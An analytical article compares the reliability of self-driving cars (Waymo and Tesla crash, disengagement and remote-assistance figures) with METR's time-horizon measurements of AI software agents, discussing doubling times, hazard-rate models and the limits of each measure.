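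The researchers then judged which of these crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but excluded crashes where the only injury was to someone who complained of pain but left the scene. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable, including 89 of Waymo's, 64 of which happened in driverless operation. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period, and human drivers in the same places drove about 222 billion. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes.

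The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's, which is reassuring. The results by city are less consistent. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Part of the difference probably comes from minor collisions, which IIHS counted and Waymo's injury measure excludes. Waymo's weighting towards the busiest districts may explain some of the rest. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes than among human drivers, but the sample was small.

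Sorting crashes by what a reasonable person would report involves judgement, and people actually leave about half of all crashes unreported. If the researchers counted crashes that people would not ordinarily report, the study understates Waymo's advantage. The study also relies on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily. No other company provides them, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for the rest of the industry.

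According to Fortune (2026), the transport writer David Zipper wrote in January 2026 that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The IIHS study only partly answers this because it compared miles instead of trips, and a robotaxi that avoids freeways may drive further to reach the same place.

### Horizons by failure event

Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles is one per 780,000 miles, or about 26,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. Multiplying by ln 2 gives the 50% horizon of 18,000 hours, with a Poisson interval from about 14,000 to 23,000. IIHS's 68% reduction implies one crash per 250,000 miles for human drivers in the same cities, or a horizon of about 5,800 hours.

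The table applies the same conversion to other failures, using speeds of 30 miles an hour for Waymo and for human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 40 for Tesla and for national figures, which include highways.

| Event counted as a failure | Car | Miles per event | 50% horizon | Human drivers' 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disengagement | Tesla version 14.2, supervised | 97 | 1.7 hours | – |
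| Critical disengagement | Tesla version 14, supervised | 1,950 | 34 hours | – |
| Reported disengagement | Waymo test cars, 2025 | 19,234 | 440 hours | – |
| Police-reported crash | None (US human drivers) | 303,000 | – | 5,300 hours |
| Police-reportable crash | Waymo, driverless | 780,000 | 18,000 hours | 5,800 hours |
| Crash with a reported injury | Waymo, driverless | 1.5 million | 34,000 hours | 6,100 hours |
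| Crash with an airbag deployment | Waymo, driverless | 3.4 million | 78,000 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Major crash, as Tesla defines it | Tesla, supervised | 5.3 million | 92,000 hours | 11,000 hours |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | Waymo, driverless | 90 million | 2.1 million hours | 110,000 hours |

The longest horizon in the table is more than a million times the shortest. Most of that range comes from which event is counted. For Waymo alone, the horizon differs by a factor of nearly 5,000 between reported disengagements and serious injuries.

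A crash horizon is also a poor comparison for Tesla's 34 hours because other people cause many of the crashes. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Waymo's reduction in that category is 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections, probably because careful driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. If the other driver was at fault in all 88 crashes, excluding them would nearly double Waymo's injury horizon to about 66,000 hours.

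Takeovers have the opposite problem, because many of them interrupt situations that would have ended harmlessly. Roth divided Tesla's 5.3 million miles per major crash by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, and got about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. That ratio includes only the crashes that happened despite human supervision. Nobody knows how many crashes the takeovers prevented, so the ratio doesn't show that only one takeover in 2,700 was necessary.

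The tracker's data can't show what share of critical disengagements would have become major crashes if the driver had done nothing. If it were one in ten, an unsupervised Tesla would have a major crash every 19,500 miles. To match the 660,000 miles between major crashes that Tesla gives for the average US driver, the share could be no higher than about one in 340. Without knowing the share, we can't tell how close Tesla is to human safety.

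A crash horizon also counts a drive as a success if the car stops in the road and never reaches its destination. Under METR's rule for Tesla, the same drive would count as a failure as soon as the human took over.

### How fast Waymo's crash horizon has grown

Waymo's safety page also includes an older example, with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which allows a rough estimate of growth. Subtracting these figures from the June 2026 totals leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles. The distance between airbag crashes therefore rose 2.1-fold, from 2.1 million miles to about 4.4 million. Easier streets probably do not explain the increase, since the human benchmark for the areas where Waymo drives fell only from 1.65 to 1.61 crashes per million miles.

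The 2.1-fold rise took about 16 months, which is a doubling about every 15 months. That is the time between the midpoint of the first batch of miles, around autumn 2024, and the midpoint of the second, in early 2026. Both dates are estimates based on IIHS's count of about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and Waymo's rate of more than 4 million miles a week by February 2026.

With so few crashes, the true increase could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.2-fold, which means a doubling time of about 9 to 38 months. METR's 20-month estimate for Tesla and the later 14-month estimate are both well within that range, but the 3.6-month doubling time for software is far below it.

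This is the best available answer to the commenter's objection. The leading system seems to be improving at about the pace METR found for Tesla, although its horizon is much longer. But this estimate has its own bias, because as Waymo's software improves, a growing share of its remaining crashes will be other drivers' fault, and better software can prevent only some of those. The crash horizon may then grow more slowly than the car's ability.

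### Tesla's claim of 5.3 million miles per crash

Tesla's figure comes from 830 major collisions over roughly 4.4 billion supervised miles in the US and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With so many crashes, the uncertainty from chance is only about 7%. Electrek reports that Tesla compares this figure with one major collision per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold advantage. The serious objections are to which crashes and which cars Tesla compares.

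Tesla counts crashes in its own cars when an airbag or similar device deploys. For the US average, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Many cars need towing after crashes that trigger no airbag, so the human figure includes milder collisions, though Tesla calls the sample the closest match among the government's databases. A June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) points out that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag deployments. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that a Reuters investigation found Tesla's safety statistics inflated by a factor of three. If that factor applies to the whole comparison, the eightfold advantage falls to less than threefold.

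The average American car is also more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new Tesla has. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that the fair comparison is with manually driven new Teslas. In the November 2025 figures he examined in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, FSD's advantage was 5.9-fold over the US average but only 1.8-fold over manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

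Tesla has since published a similar comparison in *Article 39*, a dashboard it prepared for European regulators. The dashboard reports major collision rates 40% to 69% lower with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. This means FSD drives 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between major collisions. Tesla acknowledges that these figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as construction zones. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, so they may use it more for easier driving.

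Tesla may also miss some crashes. It counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over and hits a barrier eight seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out. Its count also depends on the car sending data after the crash, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it received no data because the damage was so severe.

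Even a perfect count would measure a car and an attentive person working together. The 92,000-hour horizon is for the two together, so it sets no lower limit on how long the software could drive alone before failing.

### How many miles would be enough

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and the reasoning behind the rule of three. At that rate, a fleet has a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death when

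n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet would therefore need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the human one. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come close, but any death raises the requirement. Waymo says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting a limit on it. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 42 years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

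Fleets need far fewer miles to be judged on common events, which helps in assessing Tesla's young unsupervised service. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an airbag crash about every 620,000 miles, so a fleet would need about 1.9 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than they are. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covers every airbag crash, average human drivers would have had a 54% chance of driving that far without one.

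The service has since grown quickly. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), and by October 21 the total was nearly 2 million (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). That is about half of what Waymo drove in one week in February. Nearly 2 million miles without an airbag crash would just about match the human benchmark, but only if Tesla's routes were as hard as Waymo's. Lambert reports that the cars operate in small zones in six metropolitan areas, keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways. In the Bay Area, every car still has a safety driver.

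Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the second quarter of 2027. At first, owners will only be able to add their cars to the fleet Tesla manages, inside its existing zones. This is a much narrower test than the tracker's, whose volunteers can use supervised FSD almost anywhere. A long crash-free record inside the zones would not show that the time horizon on ordinary roads had risen sharply.

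### Remote assistance and stranded cars

A driverless car can ask for help without anyone recording a disengagement. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles do so. All seven refused to say, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The driverless truck company Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time, but gave no figures. Cruise did give a figure in November 2023, when it confirmed that its robotaxis relied on human assistance every four to five miles. Counting each request as a failure would give a 50% horizon of about six minutes.

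Waymo's staffing puts only a loose limit on how often its cars get remote help. It has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet that drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles per agent-hour. If each request took a minute, agents would answer one every 11 miles if they were busy half the time, or one every 570 miles if they were busy 1% of the time. The matching horizons are about 16 minutes and 13 hours, both shorter than Tesla's 34 hours between critical disengagements.

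Requests for help are not equivalent to takeovers, though. Waymo's cars keep driving while they wait, and Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Some requests are only about whether the cabin is clean. The car can also reject an agent's advice. Tesla's remote staff can, as a last resort, drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour, which is much closer to a disengagement.

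Remote help can also cause errors. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. A fair count would include such errors and the requests that the car could not have resolved alone, but no company publishes such a count.

Stranded cars are almost as hard to count. NHTSA's rule covers crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that freezes in traffic under that rule, even if it blocks an ambulance. Markey's June letter cites a report of five Waymos blocking first responders during a shooting. California's new reports on immobilized vehicles should eventually provide a count for that state.

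### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's complaint of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five of its freeway markets.

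Waymo had already tried to correct the fault. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway trips in May and filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. The problem came back after Waymo resumed the trips later in the year.

None of this shows up in the horizons calculated from crashes. Waymo says the incident on Highway 101 caused no collision or injury, and its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. The Poisson intervals and RAND's calculation also assume that failures are independent. The fault breaks that assumption because every car in a fleet with the same software may misread the same closure, whereas human drivers mostly make their own mistakes.

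Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and misreads one rare kind of lane closure. It encounters that closure on two nights, and 20 cars drive into it each time. The fleet averages one incursion per 5 million miles, even though any car that reaches such a closure is likely to fail. Because the 40 incursions come from only two independent nights, the true average distance could be anywhere from about a quarter of that estimate to eight times as long. Forty independent incursions would have determined it to within about 40%.

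More miles on ordinary roads would do little to reveal or rule out a fault like this. Before lifting the ban, the department wants Waymo to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. That requires testing how often the cars succeed in those situations, which an average over all driving cannot show.

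## Comparing the driving figure with digital task horizons

By METR's method, version 14 of Tesla's FSD has a 50% time horizon of about 34 hours between critical disengagements. In March 2026, the longest software horizon was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). The two figures measure different kinds of ability, so they do not show that AI was three times better at driving than at programming. Software is ahead when each job is held to the reliability it needs in practice. Growth rates are easier to compare. When both trends measure how fast failures become rarer, driving still improves more slowly than software, but the gap is smaller.

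### Exposure and difficulty

A longer drive is mostly more of the same work. If the hazard rate is constant, four 15-minute drives carry the same risk as a one-hour drive, so a drive's length measures how long the car is exposed to possible failure, whereas a software task's length partly measures difficulty. One of the shortest tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. An agent could do 9,600 such tasks correctly, eight hours of work for a person, and still be unable to move a Python program's work to a graphics processor, which also takes a person eight hours.

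Growth therefore means something different in each field. A car that goes 2,000 miles between failures instead of 400 has become five times more reliable at the same job. If the slope of METR's curve is 0.6, an agent whose horizon grows fivefold succeeds half the time at tasks its predecessor completed a fifth of the time.

Difficulty increases more with task length in some sets of digital tasks than in others. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, AI success rates fall much more steeply as human completion time rises than they do on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that the hard LiveCodeBench problems are harder in ways other than length. It assumed that these problems take a person five times as long as the easy ones, but they would have to take about 40 times as long to give the same slope as METR's tasks.

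Exposure and difficulty are not fully separate. To go from 400 miles between failures to 2,000, a car must handle situations that were too rare to matter much before, some of which are hard. But the horizon measures only how often the car fails, not how hard the situations were. Fithian notes that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty in robotics. For driving, rating how demanding each stretch of road is might work better.

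### How success falls with length

Under a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is ln 2 / ln(1/0.8), or 3.1, times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 69 times shorter. On METR's logistic curve, the number of times one must halve the 50% horizon to reach a success rate p is

ln(p / (1 − p)) / β.

With a slope β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings shorter than the 50% horizon, a factor of 5, and the 99% horizon is 7.7 halvings shorter, a factor of about 200. The software paper reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. This agrees with the logistic curve but is weak evidence for it, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve and acknowledges that they are not fully independent estimates.

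Beyond the 50% horizon, the logistic curve gives a higher chance of success than a constant hazard rate does. The chance is 35% rather than 25% at twice the horizon, and 12% rather than 0.1% at ten times the horizon.

The logistic curve falls more slowly partly because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. An agent with a five-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 93% chance of completing a 15-minute task, so it would complete four unrelated ones in a row 75% of the time. Yet the curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a single one-hour task. The agent is more likely to meet an unusually hard task when it attempts four than when it attempts one.

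### Ord's half-life model

Ord proposed that software agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord explained this by describing a long task as a chain of steps, in which failing any step fails the whole task. If he was right, software and driving would follow the same curve, which would make it much more reasonable to put them on one chart.

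The model fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve did, with one parameter per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The model fitted human performance less well. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

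Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change during a task:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

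The table shows how many times shorter than the 50% horizon each curve makes the horizons at higher success rates.

| Chance of success | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 13 | 23 |
| 99% | 69 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 690 | 2,900 | 54,000 |

The data cannot show which software column is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. The two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of about six in the table, and by a factor of 20 for the fitted curves, according to Ord. Even the 80% horizon is disputed. METR's alternative curves raise it by up to 100% for recent models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates it about tenfold by ignoring how much tasks vary in difficulty.

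The logistic fit can also shorten a model's 50% horizon when its record improves. When METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happens because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. A Tesla's horizon is a mean time between failures, so removing failures from its record can only lengthen it.

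Hamilton's falling hazard rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, which is why Zhao compared repeated runs of the same task. If each task had its own constant failure rate, the horizon for four successes in a row would be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which that horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so repeated runs have the same result more often than constant failure rates would predict. Fithian also found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

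Zhao found no sign that the hazard rate falls within a task. Comparing runs from separate batches suggested that it rises for all five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, three of five models showed a rise, but none of ten did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The estimates assume that runs in different batches are independent, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

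A rising hazard rate could mean that errors compound as the agent works, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. The second is to be expected if task length partly measures difficulty, and METR's data cannot rule out either. The software results therefore give little support for the constant hazard rate that METR assumes for driving.

### The reliability each job needs

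A coding agent that succeeds half the time can be useful, because someone can check its work and run it again. If attempts were independent, at least one of four tries would succeed 94% of the time. In practice rerunning helps less, because an agent fails some tasks every time. GPT-5 did so on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If it always succeeds on another third and has an even chance on the third where its results were mixed, four tries raise its success rate only from 50% to 65%.

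Checking also has to take little effort. METR says that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. It also says that halving the number of human interventions does not double the amount of work automated, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

A car that completes only half its drives can't be left unsupervised, and there is no second attempt after a crash. Supervised driving is arguably the counterpart of using a coding agent and checking its work, and Tesla's customers evidently find it useful. But a programmer can often review in minutes what would have taken hours to write, whereas a driver has to watch the road for the whole trip. Fewer takeovers make the trip more pleasant without freeing the driver's time. Most of the time savings come only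 when the car is reliable enough to need no driver.

The choice of success rate can reverse the order of the two fields:

| Chance of success | Claude Opus 4.6, software | Tesla version 14, critical disengagements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 10.9 hours |
| 99% | about 20 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 99.99% | – | 18 seconds |

The software figure at 99% extends METR's fitted curve far beyond what its tasks can support, so it mainly reflects how shallow that curve is. At every success rate in the table, the car has the longer horizon. But if a coding agent is useful at 80% and a driverless car needs 99.99%, the horizons to compare are 70 minutes of programming and 18 seconds of driving. To have a 99.99% chance of finishing a half-hour trip, a car would need a 50% horizon of about 3,500 hours, 100 times that of version 14.

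Software also reaches higher reliability sooner than driving, even though its curve puts a wider gap between the 50% and 99% horizons. With a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% software horizon would reach the current 50% horizon in a little over two years, compared with about ten years for driving.

### Errors that an agent can undo

A software agent can make a mistake, see a test fail and try something else. Its failure rate is the rate at which it makes errors multiplied by the share it never corrects. Suppose an agent makes one error for every half-hour of human work and corrects 90% of its errors. It then fails once in five hours. If it learns to correct 95%, it fails once in ten hours, although it makes as many errors as before.

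Better recovery from mistakes seems to explain some of the growth in software horizons. METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, an older version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. The number of runs abandoned too early rose from 8 to 16, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

A car has much less time to correct an error than an AI doing a digital task. At 60 miles an hour it covers 88 feet every second, so it must correct a drift towards another lane almost at once. It can still recover from many errors, for example by braking harder after braking late or finding another route after missing a turn. Some software errors are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. METR's software tasks involve no other people and place few limits on resources, so they probably contain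 fewer chances to make permanent errors than real work does.

Supervision makes this difference look larger than it is, because a takeover counts as a failure even if the car would have corrected itself. If software agents were scored similarly, with an engineer stopping each run at the first worrying command, many runs that now count as successes would count as failures, and the software horizon would be shorter.

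### Human judgement, fixed tests and real use

METR's software tasks have a fixed standard of success. For most tasks, the standard is the target the human testers were also trying to reach. For a group of eight-hour research tasks, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Driver takeovers have no fixed standard because they depend on how much risk each driver will accept.

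The fixed standard also has a drawback, since a program can check only some of what makes work good. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Its November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A software horizon based on what a careful reviewer would accept would therefore be shorter than the published one and more comparable to the driving figure.

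Driving data have the advantage of coming from real use, whereas METR expects benchmarks to be easier than the work they represent. In the software paper, models did worse on messier tasks, such as those with changing conditions or limited resources, than on other tasks of the same length. A software horizon also depends on whose times are used as the human baseline. When METR took issues from its own code, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained it. The agents' results matched the contractors' times, so a horizon based on the maintainers' times would be several times shorter. The choice of human matters little in driving, because an expert and an ordinary driver cover a road at much the same speed.

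The Tesla data comes from real use, but it isn't necessarily representative because owners decide where to switch the system on. METR's benchmarks at least use the same tasks for every model.

### Whether doubling times can be compared

METR can accept most of these differences and still defend comparing growth rates. If a difference multiplies every version's horizon by the same number, it moves the line on the chart up or down without changing its slope. METR says horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

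Several of METR's results support this defence. The software paper found that the 50% horizon was about five times longer than the 80% horizon, but the two doubled at nearly the same rate, every 207 and 204 days respectively. Messier tasks had lower success rates but similar trends. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at similar rates.

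The defence fails when the multiplier itself changes over time. Growth rates in doublings per year simply add:

measured growth = true growth + growth of the multiplier.

The table shows what the true doubling time would be, instead of METR's 20 months, if the measurement had also been changing. Roads are "harder" by a given amount if the same software fails that much more often on them.

| Change each year | True doubling time |
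|---|---|
| Drivers take over 20% less often in the same situation | 43 months |
| Drivers take over 10% less often in the same situation | 27 months |
| None | 20 months |
| Roads become 10% harder | 16 months |
| Roads become 20% harder | 14 months |

Modest changes in drivers or roads can therefore double the estimate or cut it by a third. However, no plausible shift to harder roads could hide growth as fast as that of time horizons on software tasks.

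Changing which event is counted distorts the doubling time more. Suppose a three-year series begins with all disengagements and ends with only critical ones, which are about a fifth as common. The switch adds 2.3 apparent doublings to the 1.8 real ones, so the doubling time appears to be about 9 months instead of 20. Even without a switch, the two measures have grown at different rates since version 12.3, so neither growth rate can be used in place of the other.

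Software trends have this problem too. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. METR thinks the people who estimated task lengths for SWE-bench underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. That lowers the horizons of weaker models most, so growth looks faster. The driving conversion avoids this particular error because it applies the same assumed speeds to every version.

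When the shape of the success curve changes, the 50% and 80% horizons also grow at different rates. In the roughly one year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold but the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold, which implies doubling times of roughly three and five months. This difference may be mostly an artefact of failures on easy tasks. When METR gave all models the same slope, which best predicted results on unseen tasks, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 8 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, the usual factor of five apart. However, a common slope forces the horizons at all success rates to grow at the same rate, so this fit cannot be used to test whether they do.

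Even with a constant multiplier, a doubling represents a larger improvement in driving than in software. It halves the failure rate in driving but, with a slope of 0.6, divides the odds of failure in software by only 1.8. Halving the failure rate on short software tasks therefore takes 0.693 / 0.6, or about 1.16, doublings of the horizon. At the 2019 to 2025 pace, this takes about 8 months instead of 7. At the pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, it takes 4.2 months instead of 3.6, or about 6 months with the shallower slope of Opus 4.6.

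Tesla's rate of critical disengagements halved about every 14 months on the data to June 2026. By this measure, AI improved between 2.3 and 3.3 times as fast at software tasks as at driving, compared with nearly four times as fast when measured by horizon doubling times. The software estimate depends on the easy end of METR's curve, where agents fail more often than the curve predicts. If those failures are not becoming rarer as quickly as the curve implies, the gap is even smaller.

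## Why driving has improved more slowly than digital work

Driving horizons probably double more slowly than software horizons because computers can run and score digital tasks automatically. A model can practise on these tasks in bulk, while a driving system has to learn from real roads or imperfect simulations. Tesla's fleet has roughly 15,000 critical disengagements a day, so a shortage of failures to learn from is not the main obstacle. Larger networks are the most likely explanation for the faster gains since late 2025, but Tesla changed too many things at once for anyone to be sure.

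### Practice and automatic scoring

METR suggests that benchmark tasks are easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. If so, growth should be fastest where attempts are easiest to score. The doubling times fit this pattern, at about three months for contest mathematics, four for software and 20 for driving.

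A commenter on METR's preliminary results made the same argument about mathematics, where the problems need no images or tools and a known answer leaves the model little room to cheat. He thought he would have predicted that time horizons would grow fastest in mathematics and slowest in Tesla's self-driving, but he admitted that he had already seen the results.

Computer use provides a better test. Like driving, it requires a system to interpret images and act on them, and more than three-quarters of a sample of failures on one computer-use benchmark involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But software can score and reset the tasks. If the difficulty of seeing and acting had slowed progress in driving, computer use should have improved slowly too. Its time horizons are short, but they have grown about as fast as those for software tasks. METR is very uncertain about this estimate, so this evidence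 only modestly favours the scoring explanation.

Driving systems often learn by imitating human drivers, which gives them little practice at correcting their own mistakes. A car that drifts slightly out of position enters situations the human drivers rarely faced, and its errors can compound. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey on Nvidia's research site, describes the remedy as closed-loop training, in which the system experiences the consequences of its own actions. Closed-loop training has become harder as companies adopt end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into driving actions. A simulator must now generate realistic images as well as realistic traffic, which is expensive, and skills learned in simulation may not carry over to the road.

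Tesla also relies on people to judge its cars' driving. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2026), describes hundreds of workers in Utah who label video of good and bad driving and pass problems to engineers. Former employees said that each update improved some behaviours and worsened others. Screens in the office showed miles between interventions, and one former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market". Such swings would be expected if Tesla had no cheap, reliable way to test a new version on every situation before release, but the evidence for them is one person's recollection.

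### How many failures Tesla's fleet has

Driving may also have improved more slowly because good systems fail too rarely to provide enough failures to learn from. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) puts the Tesla fleet's supervised driving at about 29 million miles a day in late April 2026. Dividing that by the distance between failures gives the number of failures a day. The table also shows how long the fleet would take to record 200 failures on one version. Distinguishing a 20% difference between two versions from chance requires roughly that many failures on each.

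| Event | Miles per event | Events per day | Time to record 200, whole fleet | Time to record 200, 1% of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disengagement | 97 | 299,000 | 1 minute | 1.6 hours |
| Critical disengagement | 1,950 | 14,900 | 19 minutes | 32 hours |
| Major crash | 5.3 million | 5.5 | 37 days | 10 years |

The first two distances come from the volunteers' tracker and may not represent ordinary owners' driving, but even if they are off by a factor of five, there would still be about 3,000 critical disengagements a day. The fleet has also grown. Jin (2026) reports in *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают* that it was driving about 13.7 billion miles a year by July, or 37 million a day. If version 15 really drives 50,000 miles between critical interventions, that fleet would still have about 750 critical interventions a day.

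Even unusual kinds of takeover are common at this scale. At the April mileage, a situation that causes one in 10,000 critical disengagements would occur about 540 times a year, while a situation that causes one in 1,000 major crashes would occur twice. Tesla can therefore find out within days whether a new version needs fewer takeovers, but it would learn almost nothing about crashes from an early release to 1% of cars.

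Finding and labelling the useful moments is harder than recording them. *WOD-E2E* describes Waymo's rare-events dataset, which contains about 12 hours of situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that means a share of driving time, collecting them would take at least 40,000 hours of driving. Tesla's fleet drives 18 times that much in a day, assuming an average speed of 40 miles an hour. But Tesla's Utah office had only about 300 labellers in mid-2025. If they did nothing but review critical disengagements, each would have 50 a day. Reviewing disengagements of all kinds would mean 1,000 a day each, with under 30 seconds for each one.

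Tesla's reliability has not risen consistently with its mileage, as it should have if the amount of data were the main limit. Owners' supervised driving grew from 80 million miles in 2022 to 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati (2026), and more than tripled from 2023 to 2024 alone. Yet reliability barely changed from June 2023 to February 2025. Between 2025 and mid-2026, mileage tripled again and the distance between critical disengagements rose about fivefold.

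Tesla's own mileage target has not been a good predictor of when unsupervised driving would arrive either. According to Electrek, Elon Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of data, having earlier suggested 6 billion. The fleet passed 10 billion within months, but by then Musk had delayed unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. In October, Lambert reported a further delay to 2027.

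Waymo's record is also evidence against the idea that progress has been slow because failures are scarce. Waymo reported 174 disengagements by its test cars in California in the year to November 2025, while Tesla's fleet has about that many critical disengagements every 17 minutes. Waymo's stricter definition explains some of that difference, but probably not most of it. Yet Waymo seems to have improved at a similar pace with far fewer failures to study.

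### The computer in the car

A self-driving car has to make decisions within a fraction of a second on the computer it carries, while a software agent can run in a data centre and take minutes over a decision. METR gave its software agents enough computing time that adding more no longer helped, but a car in traffic can't be given extra time.

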